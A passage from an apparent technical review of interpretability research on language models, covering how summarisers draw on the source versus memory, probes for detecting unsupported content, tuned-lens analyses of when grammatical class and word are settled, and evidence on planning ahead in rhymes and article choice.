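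In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks*, Mishra (2025) compared attention in models before and after training on summaries. Attention became more focused in 62% of the heads, and layers 2, 3 and 5 changed most. This is consistent with more selective use of the document, although a head can also become more focused by attending to the last word of the summary so far.

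Low entropy and a word pair that matches the article don't prove that the model copied. A model that has written "Barack" will be almost certain that the next word is "Obama", whether or not the article contains that pair.

### Taking the article away

Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, tested this directly. They let BART write a summary, then went back to each step and compared the next-word probabilities of three versions of the model:

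- BART before its training on summaries, given only the summary so far,
- BART after that training, also given only the summary so far,
- the same trained summariser with the full article.

They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities by adding up the differences for all tokens:

D(P, Q) = Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The result is 0 if the two are identical and 2 if they have no likely words in common.

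One summary of an article about the 2016 London mayoral election contains the names "David Cameron" and "Sadiq Khan". After "Sadiq", the summariser gave "Khan" a probability of 0.99 both with and without the article, so the distance between the two predictions is at most 0.02. After "David", it gave "Cameron" a probability of 0.99 with the article and 0.01 without it, so the distance is at least 1.96. A probe that predicted "person" before "Khan" and "Cameron" would be right both times, even though only the prediction of "Cameron" depended on the article.

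For each step, Xu and Durrett measured the distance from the full summariser to each of two versions without the article. They used these distances to sort the steps into four main groups. The shares are for XSum, and about 8% of the steps fall between the groups.

| Group | Untrained on summaries, no article | Trained on summaries, no article | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language knowledge | close (0 to 0.5) | close (0 to 0.5) | 17.6% |
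| Needs the article | far (0.5 to 2) | far (0.5 to 2) | 69.6% |
| Learned from summaries | far (1.5 to 2) | close (0 to 0.5) | 2.1% |
| Learned in earlier training | close (0 to 0.5) | far (1.5 to 2) | 2.5% |

About half of the words in the first group are prepositions and determiners. Others complete a familiar name, such as "Nations" after "United". In the group that needs the article, the most common classes are nouns, verbs and proper nouns. These results suggest roughly how the missing baseline for Jiang and colleagues' probes might perform. A probe that received only the earlier words of the summary would probably predict function words well and nouns and verbs much less well. It could still get many of their tags right, because a word's class is easier to predict than the word itself.

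The two small groups contain the clearest signs of memorisation. Some XSum summaries begin with a stock phrase about a "series of letters from African journalists", and the trained summariser could continue it without an article as input. In the XSum training summaries, "from" follows "letters" 49% of the time, compared with 3% in CNN/Daily Mail.

On CNN/Daily Mail, the surprising cases were those where BART could predict the next word without the article before it was trained on summaries, but not after. In a summary about a woman who wanted to look like Kylie Jenner, the original BART gave "Jenner" a probability of 0.99 after "Kylie". After training on summaries, still without the article, it predicted "Minogue". Xu and Durrett suspected that BART's original training data included some of the test material. They searched a public web collection similar to those used to train such models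 and found 512 of the 11,490 test examples in it, or about 4.5%. They couldn't check BART's actual training data, so the overlap makes memorisation plausible but doesn't prove it.

### Words that need both the article and memory

Many words depend on both the article and the model's memory. In the passage that Xu and Durrett print from the mayoral article, Cameron appears only as "the prime minister". When they showed the summariser just the word "minister", the probability of "Cameron", a name the model had to supply from memory, rose from 0.01 to 0.90. Hiding "Khan" in the article lowered the probability of the first piece of "Sadiq" from 0.97 to 0.38. Jiang and colleagues had noticed that summarisers add first names to surnames, and here the surname in the article seems to trigger the addition.

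Xu and Durrett compared several ways of scoring how important each article word is to the prediction, and tested the scores by showing or hiding the top-ranked words. Integrated gradients worked best. This method changes the input in small steps from a blank text to the real article and adds up how strongly each word affects the prediction at each step. Attention weights, the more common choice, did less well.

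The researchers also gave the summariser one sentence at a time. On XSum, the best single sentence gave the chosen word a probability of at least 0.96 in half of the cases. Other words needed two sentences. In a story about a mountain biker called Atherton, the name of the organiser, "UCI", had a probability of 0.09 with one sentence and 0.16 with another, but 0.71 with both. The name was not in the article, so the model presumably inferred the event from the two sentences and supplied the organiser's name from its training.

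Combining sentences can also cause mistakes. An article about the Olympic rider Charlotte Dujardin said that her horse, Valegro, would retire after the Rio games. The summary said that Dujardin would retire. Her name and the retirement both came from the article, so these words would pass a test for dependence on the source. A part-of-speech or entity probe wouldn't reveal the error either, because a person's name was the right kind of word in that position.

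One objection to the whole approach is that a summariser always has an article in normal use and may behave oddly without one. Even when the probabilities match, the calculations may differ. With the article present, the summariser could have copied "Khan" even though it could also have produced the name from memory. Xu and Durrett accept this and claim only that the summary so far was sufficient for the prediction. A large distance is stronger evidence, because it shows that removing the article changes the prediction.

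*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) extends the same comparison to whole books. It compares summaries that language models wrote with the full text in front of them to summaries they wrote from memory. Having the text improved the summaries of most books, but not all. So a good summary of a well-known book is weak evidence that the model used the text.

### Can a probe of the encoder explain a wrong number?

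Suppose an article reports that prices rose by 10.3% and its summary gives the figure as 13%. The fault could lie in the encoder's vectors or in the decoder's use of them. Researchers have tested the first possibility by training probes to recover quantities from the encoders of summarisers such as PEGASUS, BART and T5. The probes had to convert "10.3%" into 0.103, for example, or add two numbers. None of the encoders consistently did better than simple baselines, including a Transformer with random weights.

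This makes the encoder a possible source of errors, but a poor score on such a test can't explain a particular error. To write "10.3%" correctly, the decoder only has to find and copy those tokens, which doesn't require their numerical value. The test also used isolated quantities rather than articles. Even a perfect encoder score wouldn't show whether the decoder attended to the right number, took a different one from the article, or supplied one from memory. Removing the number from the article and measuring the effect on the summary would be more informative.

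### Tracing the probability of one word

For decoder-only language models, *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) splits the probability of each word into contributions from seven sources, including the document, the model's earlier output and the feed-forward steps.

The method applies a lens to the vector at the position just before a word, at every stage of the calculation, and reads off the probability of the word the model went on to write. Suppose "Lisbon" has a probability of 0.01 before one layer's attention step, 0.41 after it, and 0.46 after the feed-forward step. Attention contributed 0.40 and the feed-forward step 0.05. If attention had a single head with three quarters of its weight on the document, the document's share of attention's contribution would be 0.30. The contributions from all layers, plus the starting value and the effect of the final normalisation, add up exactly to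 the word's probability.

Lu and colleagues then averaged the contributions for each part of speech and trained a classifier to detect responses with unsupported content. The grouping makes sense because a small contribution from the document is normal for "the" but suspicious for a name. They tested the method on RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and data descriptions written by language models, in which people marked every unsupported passage. In all seven combinations of model and dataset they compared, grouping by part of speech gave a better F1 score than averaging over all words.

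The signs of an error differed between models, however. A large contribution from the final normalisation to numerals was a sign of an error in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, but of a correct response in the 13-billion version. The most useful signal was the document's contribution to nouns in Llama 2 and to prepositions in Llama 3.

The seven shares also don't strictly show where information came from. When the model attends to an earlier word of its summary, that word's vector may already contain information from the article, which the method would count as coming from the model's earlier output.

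*TrueBrief* (2026) applies a similar idea to summaries by small language models. It combines the written word's probability at every layer with the ratio between attention to the source and attention to the new text. Both methods use vectors from before the word is written, but they work only once the chosen word is known, so they explain or check the choice rather than forecast it.

### Probes for unsupported content

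In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained probes to detect unsupported words from the hidden states alone. They had Llama-2-13B summarise CNN/Daily Mail articles, and three people marked the unsupported passages in each of 4,684 summaries. About 28% of the summaries contained at least one.

Their probe judges each word from the state computed *after* the model has read it, which is decoder state i+1 for word i in the notation used here. These are the F1 scores for deciding whether a summary contains anything unsupported.

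| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Guessing at the best rate | 0.43 |
| Another expert annotator | 0.55 |
| Probability the model gave to its own summary | 0.64 |
| Best existing checker of summaries | 0.68 |
| Probes of all layers combined | 0.75 |

The probe's lead over the expert is less impressive than it looks, because the probe trained on about 3,300 summaries labelled by the same group of annotators who supplied the correct answers for the test. The expert could consult those examples but presumably didn't learn the annotators' habits as thoroughly. The model's own probability is a more interesting comparison, because it comes from the output and needs no probe. It closed about two thirds of the gap between guessing and the probe.

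CH-Wang and colleagues also tested the probe on human summaries, half of which contained errors that people had deliberately inserted. A probe that always answered "unsupported" would have scored 0.67, but the probe trained on the model's own mistakes scored 0.17. It had apparently learned signs of Llama's mistakes that were mostly missing from the errors people wrote.

States taken after a word seem to contain the results of reading the text and comparing it with the source, which any capable model can do, rather than something specific to the act of writing, such as a sign that the model was making something up. When the same researchers ran the finished texts through the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, probes of those models did about as well, although neither had written the summaries. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, report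 the same for question answering, where a second model's states could reveal the start of an unsupported passage as well as the writer's own states, or better, even when the second model was smaller.

Finding the exact start of an unsupported passage is much harder than judging a whole response. Gupta and Buscaldi's best F1 scores for models probing their own output were between 0.28 and 0.35, and some of their classifiers could also use later words.

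Scores are higher for whole responses. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, also use states from after each word. They break each state into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, then keep each feature's highest value in the response. On RAGTruth, their detector reached an AUC of 0.84 for Llama-2-7B and 0.90 for the 13B version. (AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random faulty case above a random sound one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Lu and colleagues' method, which uses states from before each word, scored 0.79 and 0.87. The difference could come from when the states are taken or from the rest of the design.

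### Is there a warning before the word?

A signal available before the decoder picks a word would be more useful, since a system could then stop the decoder in time. Entropy is one candidate, because it doesn't depend on which word the decoder picks. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, computed it for four language models on RAGTruth. Entropy gave an AUC of nearly 0.8 at the first token of an unsupported passage, but was only slightly better than guessing for the following tokens.

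One would expect this if the model is uncertain only at the start of an invented detail. If the article doesn't say when the pilot was arrested, the decoder may spread probability across several days of the week. Once it has written "on Tuesday", the word "morning" can follow with little uncertainty, even though the article doesn't support that either. Snel and Oh combined summaries with the other tasks, so the figures for summaries alone may differ.

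A probe that reads the state after each word has an advantage on these later tokens. In the same collection, Itkin (2026) found in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* that a word had a 90% chance of being unsupported if the previous word was, and only a 0.6% chance otherwise. A detector that flags one unsupported word can therefore get most of the rest of the passage right by labelling the words that follow as unsupported too.

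Itkin's own detector uses properties of the text, such as whether a word occurs in the source, and the judgements of two other models. It processes the whole response in both directions but has no access to the states of the model that generated it. It reached an AUC of 0.84 for individual words. A probe of hidden states would have to add something to a baseline like this.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, studied tasks other than summarisation. They combined everything available from the output into one strong baseline. Adding the hidden states raised AUC by about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple-choice questions.

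None of these studies trains a probe to predict whether the next word will be unsupported using only the decoder state before that word. CH-Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that this state already contains the signal, and their labelled summaries would be enough to test it. The test would pair decoder state i, instead of state i+1, with the label of word i, score only the first word of each unsupported passage, and check whether the probe does better than entropy.

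## Do large language models settle a word's grammar before the word itself?

Jiang and colleagues inferred that the next word's class is settled gradually, because probe scores rose through six layers. Large language models have dozens of layers, and researchers can use a lens to follow the forecast of the next word through all of them without training a probe on grammatical labels. Words like "the" and "of" emerge many layers before nouns and verbs. This seems to suggest that grammar comes first, but the order is hard to interpret because a lens ranks words rather than classes.

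### How a lens works

The simplest version, the logit lens, applies the model's last step to a vector from an earlier layer. For the vector h_l at layer l:

logit lens: p_l = softmax(Eᵀ Norm(h_l))

Norm is the model's final normalisation, and E is again the table of token vectors. At the last layer, the formula gives the model's own probabilities. At layer 10, it gives the probabilities the model would produce if the later layers did nothing.

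However, training doesn't force layer 10 to store its forecast in the format that the last step expects. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives implausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. The paper's solution, the tuned lens, adds a learned linear correction for each layer:

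tuned lens: p_l = softmax(Eᵀ Norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

The language model stays frozen, while training adjusts the matrix A_l and the vector b_l to bring p_l as close as possible to the model's final probabilities p. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical:

KL(p ‖ p_l) = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / p_l(v))

The tuned lens predicts text better than the logit lens and comes closer to the final layer's probabilities. It is a linear probe trained with the model's own prediction as the label. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the correction it learns has nearly 17 million parameters per layer, so some of what a tuned lens shows could come from the lens's own training.

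If an early vector contained no information about the next word, the lens could do no better than learn the model's average forecast and repeat it at every position. It would then always rank a very common token first, perhaps "the", although the model had made no such prediction.

### Common words appear first

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied tuned lenses to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. These models are old by current standards, but anyone can inspect their internal states. The researchers cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded which token ranked first at each layer.

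The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of English Wikipedia. In Pythia-6.9B, one of them was the top prediction more than 75% of the time at layer 1, but only about a third of the time in the final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced almost 80% of the very common tokens that ranked first at layer 1, and nearly all of the rarer ones.

Gupta and colleagues describe the early predictions as statistical guesses that later layers refine. But the same pattern could arise if the early layers made no prediction and the lens defaulted to frequent words. To test whether training had biased the lens this way, they trained one with 1,000 times fewer updates for the most frequent token, and that token still dominated the early predictions. So the frequency of common words in the lens's training probably doesn't fully explain why it predicts them. It is still unclear whether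 the model itself makes these early guesses or the lens produces them because common words are the best prediction from a nearly uninformative vector.

They then sorted the model's predicted words by part of speech and recorded the first layer at which each word ranked first. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which each have 32 layers, determiners first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average. Prepositions and punctuation also reached it early, while adjectives, verbs and nouns reached it closer to layer 20. At layer 10, the lens's top-ranked word was almost twice as likely to match the model's final prediction when that prediction was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a content word.

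This doesn't show that the models settle a word's class before the word. An early layer that always ranks "the" first will be right whenever the model's final choice is "the", and each of these cases counts as an early success. Gupta and colleagues also recorded the last time each word reached first place and got similar results, but a default guess that no later layer overturned would pass this test too.

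Once the model has settled on a class, it also has only a handful of determiners to choose from, but thousands of nouns. Nouns would therefore take longer to reach first place even if the model settled both classes at layer 5. And when a determiner ranks first at layer 5, the class and the word appear at the same layer, so the ranking doesn't show that the model settled the class first.

The ranking can even obscure a grammatical class that is already clear. As in the earlier example with "are", the top word can belong to one class while the words of another class have more probability in total.

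### The missing comparison

A better test would compare the probability of the right class with the probability of the right word at every layer. For the class, one can add up the lens's probabilities P_l by part of speech, as in the earlier sum for the model's output. If each word belongs to one class, the word's probability splits into two factors:

P_l(word) = P_l(class) × P_l(word | class)

The table shows what the result could look like for "pilot" after "Officers in Lisbon arrested a". The figures are invented.

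| Layer | Any noun | "pilot" | Share of "pilot" among nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 80% | 0.8% | 1% |
| 20 | 90% | 36% | 40% |
| 32 | 95% | 76% | 80% |

Here the word's class is nearly settled by layer 10, while the choice among nouns is still far from settled. If the last column rose as early as the second, the model would be settling the class and the word together.

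Comparing when the word and its grammatical class pass 50% requires control groups, such as the groups by topic suggested earlier. A class can never have a lower probability than one of its members, so any large group that contains "pilot", even a random one, would pass 50% first. Gupta and colleagues used publicly available lenses, so other researchers could sum the probabilities for each group without training anything new.

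Another of their experiments comes closer to showing that models settle on a group of words before choosing one of them. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with the answers A to D, and sentences to label "positive" or "negative". By the middle layers, the valid answers ranked highest, and the later layers reordered them.

They also tested this without the lens, by copying the model's state from a sentiment question into a run on a multiple-choice question. When the copied state came from an early layer, Pythia-6.9B still answered with one of the four letters. When it came from a later layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative", so by then the state had fixed the set of possible answers. But the experiment didn't test swapping one answer for another within a set, such as A for B, so only the lens indicates that the choice within the set comes later. These answers also appeared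 in the prompt, which makes them a much easier group than English nouns.

Some research finds that classes come before words over the course of training, rather than from layer to layer. Using a simplified mathematical model, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) show in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* that a model learns the strongest patterns in next-word statistics first. In their toy example, the strongest pattern separates plants from animals, and a weaker one separates mammals from other animals.

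Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small Transformers on artificial languages. In one language, the correct next token after an input combining a shade of red with a kind of circle was "red circle". Early in training, the states for "red circle" and "red square" became similar, although nothing in the correct answers marked them as related. With enough training and a large enough model, the states came to reflect only the exact next token. This exact grouping was generally strongest near the output, while shared attributes could remain visible in earlier layers. That is the order one would expect if classes came first, but a language with eight possible answers is far simpler than English.

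### Does predicting a word resemble naming its class?

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) compares how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech. In the part-of-speech task, GPT-2 received a list such as "tree: noun; run: verb; quick: adverb; fluffy:" and had to continue it with "adjective".

They located the parts of GPT-2 that matter for this task and made variants of the model by altering the other parts. They then tested whether the internal vectors of two variants resembled each other more than they resembled the vectors from next-word prediction, and repeated the comparison with the two tasks swapped. The score is 0 if each kind of vector is always closer to its own kind, and 1 if neither is consistently closer, in which case the two calculations look alike. In an earlier test on a task that GPT-2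 and Pythia are known to solve differently, the average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

Next-word prediction scored 0.48 against part-of-speech identification. By the score's formula, vectors were closer to their own kind in about three quarters of the comparisons, where half would indicate no difference. Articles and prepositions scored no higher than words in general, but closing brackets, closing quotation marks and sentence-final punctuation scored clearly higher. Sun and Toneva suggest that articles and prepositions depend heavily on meaning, while a closing bracket depends mostly on whether a bracket is open.

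This makes it harder to read the early arrival of determiners as a sign that grammar comes first, because GPT-2 doesn't seem to predict articles in an especially grammatical way. But the result doesn't bear directly on order, since a similarity score can't show which part of a calculation comes first. In the naming task, the model has also already read the word whose class it must name. Sun and Toneva don't report separate scores for nouns and verbs, where the difference between class and word is largest.

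### Partial parses and the next word

A model that has read half a sentence might track the sentence's grammatical structure and use it to narrow down the next word. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues tested this on two sizes of GPT-2 in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (2022). Their probes predict the kind of stack operations that Song and colleagues' summariser carries out explicitly. The most successful probe is a small network that receives only GPT-2's vectors for the top two words on the stack.

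The main test used sentences that begin like "Even though the band left the party". The band may have left a party, or the band may have left and the party may have continued, as in "Even though the band left the party went on". The two readings call for different continuations. Eisape and colleagues changed GPT-2's vectors in small steps to make the probe more confident in one reading:

ĥ = h + ε ∇P(reading | h)

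Here ∇P is the direction in which the probe's confidence rises fastest, and ε is a small step size. They then let GPT-2 predict the continuation. Pushing the vectors towards the second reading made continuations like "went on" more likely. The effect was strongest at layer 2 of the smaller, 12-layer model. The paper gives the increase there as both eightfold and 3 nats, but 3 nats would be a factor of 20, so the exact size is uncertain. Eisape and colleagues call the effects small in absolute terms. Edits based on their two other probes didn't change the predictions in the expected way.

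Hanna and Mueller (2024) object in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* that this kind of probe assumes a specific mechanism that the model is unlikely to contain. They instead broke the vectors of Pythia-70m into sparse features, as Xiong and colleagues did to detect unsupported content, and looked for features that affected the next word. Some responded to subjects, others to objects or the ends of clauses.

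The phrase "After the politician signed the bill" can be followed by a comma if "the bill" is the object of "signed", or by "was" if "the bill" is the subject of a new clause. Pythia gave the comma a higher probability in sentences of this type. When Hanna and Mueller switched on the subject features at the last noun, switched off the object features, and moved the end of the clause to the verb, "was" became more likely than the comma. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. So the model uses information about grammatical relations to predict the next word.

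But the model hadn't settled on one structure. In ambiguous sentences, more than half of the features for each reading were active at once. A probe like that of Eisape and colleagues also gave both readings a moderate probability at every layer except the last, where the probe worked poorly. If a summariser behaves similarly, its state after "Officers in Lisbon arrested" would support reading "arrested" both as a past-tense verb, with an object to follow, and as a participle, with the main verb still to come.

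Hanna and Mueller's account is incomplete. The features they identified reproduced 0.20 times the model's preference in one type of sentence and 3.48 times in another, where 1 would be a perfect match. Many influential features simply detected particular words, including "the".

Both studies show that the grammar of the words already read can influence the next word. Neither tests whether the choice between words of the same grammatical class is still undecided at that point. Testing this would require a second swap, like the earlier one between "arrested" and "detained".

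### Entity types while a model writes

In *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers* (2024), Popovič and Färber used probes to read entity types from language models as the models generated text. Their practical aim was to detect names for automated fact-checking. Running a separate model after every token slows GPT-2 XL by 44%, while their probes slow it by about 1%.

Popovič and Färber match each vector with the token the model has just read, so token i is paired with decoder state i+1 in the notation used here. Their probe therefore recognises names the model has already read, whereas the entity probe of Jiang and colleagues predicts the next one. Later words can still change a name's type, as when "New York" continues with "Film Festival", so they give the entire name the type predicted at its last token. A second probe uses attention weights to find where names begin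 and end, and it needs one more token after a name to detect that the name is complete.

On two standard collections of labelled text, Popovič and Färber's probes reached F1 scores of 85 and 79 with GPT-2 XL, while the best systems trained for the task reached 95 and 92. The probes' scores aren't comparable with the 73.3 that Jiang and colleagues report for entity types, because Popovič and Färber's probes also have to find the names.

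They then had GPT-2 XL continue 50 news texts by 100 tokens each and labelled the results by hand. F1 was 80.9 on the original texts but 74.1 on the continuations, mainly because the probes missed more names. The whole drop came from the probe for name boundaries, and retraining it on generated text raised F1 to 78.1. The probe for name types worked as well as before. This gives some reassurance about Jiang and colleagues' probes, which are trained on human summaries and tested on generated ones, because they, like the type probe, use hidden states rather than attention weights. But the test covered only one model, and recognising a name may carry over to generated text better than forecasting one.

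Researchers could turn this into a test of forecasting by keeping the vectors and shifting the labels by one token. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that the first token of a name would be the hardest to forecast. When Pythia-6.9B correctly answered a factual question with three tokens, such as "New York City", the first token reached the top rank at around layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Averaging the entity-type forecasts over all the tokens would hide this difference.

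### How far ahead does the information reach?

If a model's internal state already contained information about words beyond the next one, the model could choose the next word to fit them. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-J-6B for such information. The model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and the researchers checked whether "York" could also be recovered from the state that predicts "New".

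Linear probes worked less well than copying the hidden state into a separate run of GPT-J and letting the model continue. That run began with a prompt of ten learned vectors that contained nothing about the original text. At the best layer, this method recovered the token after next about 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that predicts each token only from the one before it.

The copied state is only partly responsible for the 48%. In Pal and colleagues' equations, the second run also receives the tokens in between, so it has "New" as well as the copied state when it predicts "York". They also used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which leaves out many of the harder cases. Accuracy was 26% where the model was less than 30% confident in its next token and 95% where it was more than 90% confident, so much of the success may come from fixed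 phrases and names.

In ordinary text, the information fades quickly. As mentioned earlier, the linear probes in *Where's the Plan?* were no better than word frequencies at eight tokens ahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* reaches a similar result without training a probe to predict words. It compresses the states from before the model starts writing into a short code, does the same for the state that produces each later token, and measures how much information the codes share:

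I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log(p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)))

The models were small and trained for the purpose. In an artificial grammar, the shared information had dropped to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens ahead. The result differed when the models had to find a path through a network of numbered points. On short paths, the early states shared more information with the second step between start and goal than with the first, perhaps because working backwards from the goal is easier. They also shared 7.6 times as much information with a correct path the model didn't take as with a false one, but only 1.45 times as much on longer paths.

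How far ahead a model's output can be predicted from its internal states depends on the task, and broad properties of an answer can be predictable long before its individual words. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, had Llama 3.1 8B explain its reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions. From the state at the end of the question, a linear probe predicted the eventual answer better than chance on all eight datasets. Other probes predicted whether a model would refuse to answer or break a required format. The probes did slightly worse when the output was longer. By analogy, a summariser's first state might indicate that the summary will report a death without indicating its tenth word's part of speech.

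None of these results proves that a model plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but the task requires no planning. By their definition, planning requires a representation of a later word that causes the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it.

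### When a later word determines an earlier one

The choice between "a" and "an" is the simplest case that meets this definition. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected answer is "an accountant", so the model has to write "an" before the noun that requires it. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

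In the larger models, they found features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Switching these off made "an" less likely. In cases the model had got wrong, making the features five times as strong made "an" much more likely, while strengthening random features didn't help. Both experiments had almost no effect on "a", presumably because the models predict "a" by default, without needing the noun's features.

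To test whether the model simply treats "an accountant" as a single unit, Hanna and Ameisen used prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to calculate that one dog remains before it can choose "is" over "are". The model used similar features there, even though "is 1" is not a fixed phrase. Results for Spanish "el" and "la" were less clear.

In these cases, the grammar-first order is almost reversed. The model may settle early that a determiner comes next, but which one it writes depends on a noun it has already partly chosen. An earlier study of "a" and "an" found that the state before the article often contains the coming noun, and Hanna and Ameisen show that the model uses it. This also suggests that the average of layer 5 for determiners mixes different cases. "An" would presumably emerge later than "the", since choosing it requires information about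 the noun, but Gupta and colleagues group all determiners together.

Rhymes require planning over a longer distance. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) calls rhyming poetry the "cleanest published test case" for this. As Hanna and Ameisen recount, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found a representation of "rabbit" that was active before the model began the second line. Changing that representation changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

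Open models have shown less advance planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) tests models with 1 to 32 billion parameters by adding a vector for a different rhyme at either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. The similarly named *Where's the Plan?* reports that in most of these models the rhyme depended on the last word rather than the line break. This makes advance planning less certain, because a model can select "night" only at the end of the second line, by attending to "fright" at the end of the first.

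*Where's the Plan?* separates the two possibilities more clearly. On ordinary text, its probes failed to predict eight tokens ahead. In its couplets, the second rhyme came on average eight tokens after the line break, yet the probes could predict it from the state at the line break, especially in larger models. The researchers then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new second lines followed the replacement rhyme. The same change had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although the probes had predicted the rhyme in those models too. Both models used the last word of the first line throughout.

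Hanna and Ameisen also found little long-range planning in Qwen3's couplets. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. In tests on ordinary prose, which is closer to a summary, the researchers strengthened the features for a chosen word. The models then sometimes wrote that word and adjusted the text before it to fit, and larger models did both more often. The models can therefore work towards a word once it is strongly represented, but these tests do not show how often they do so without intervention.
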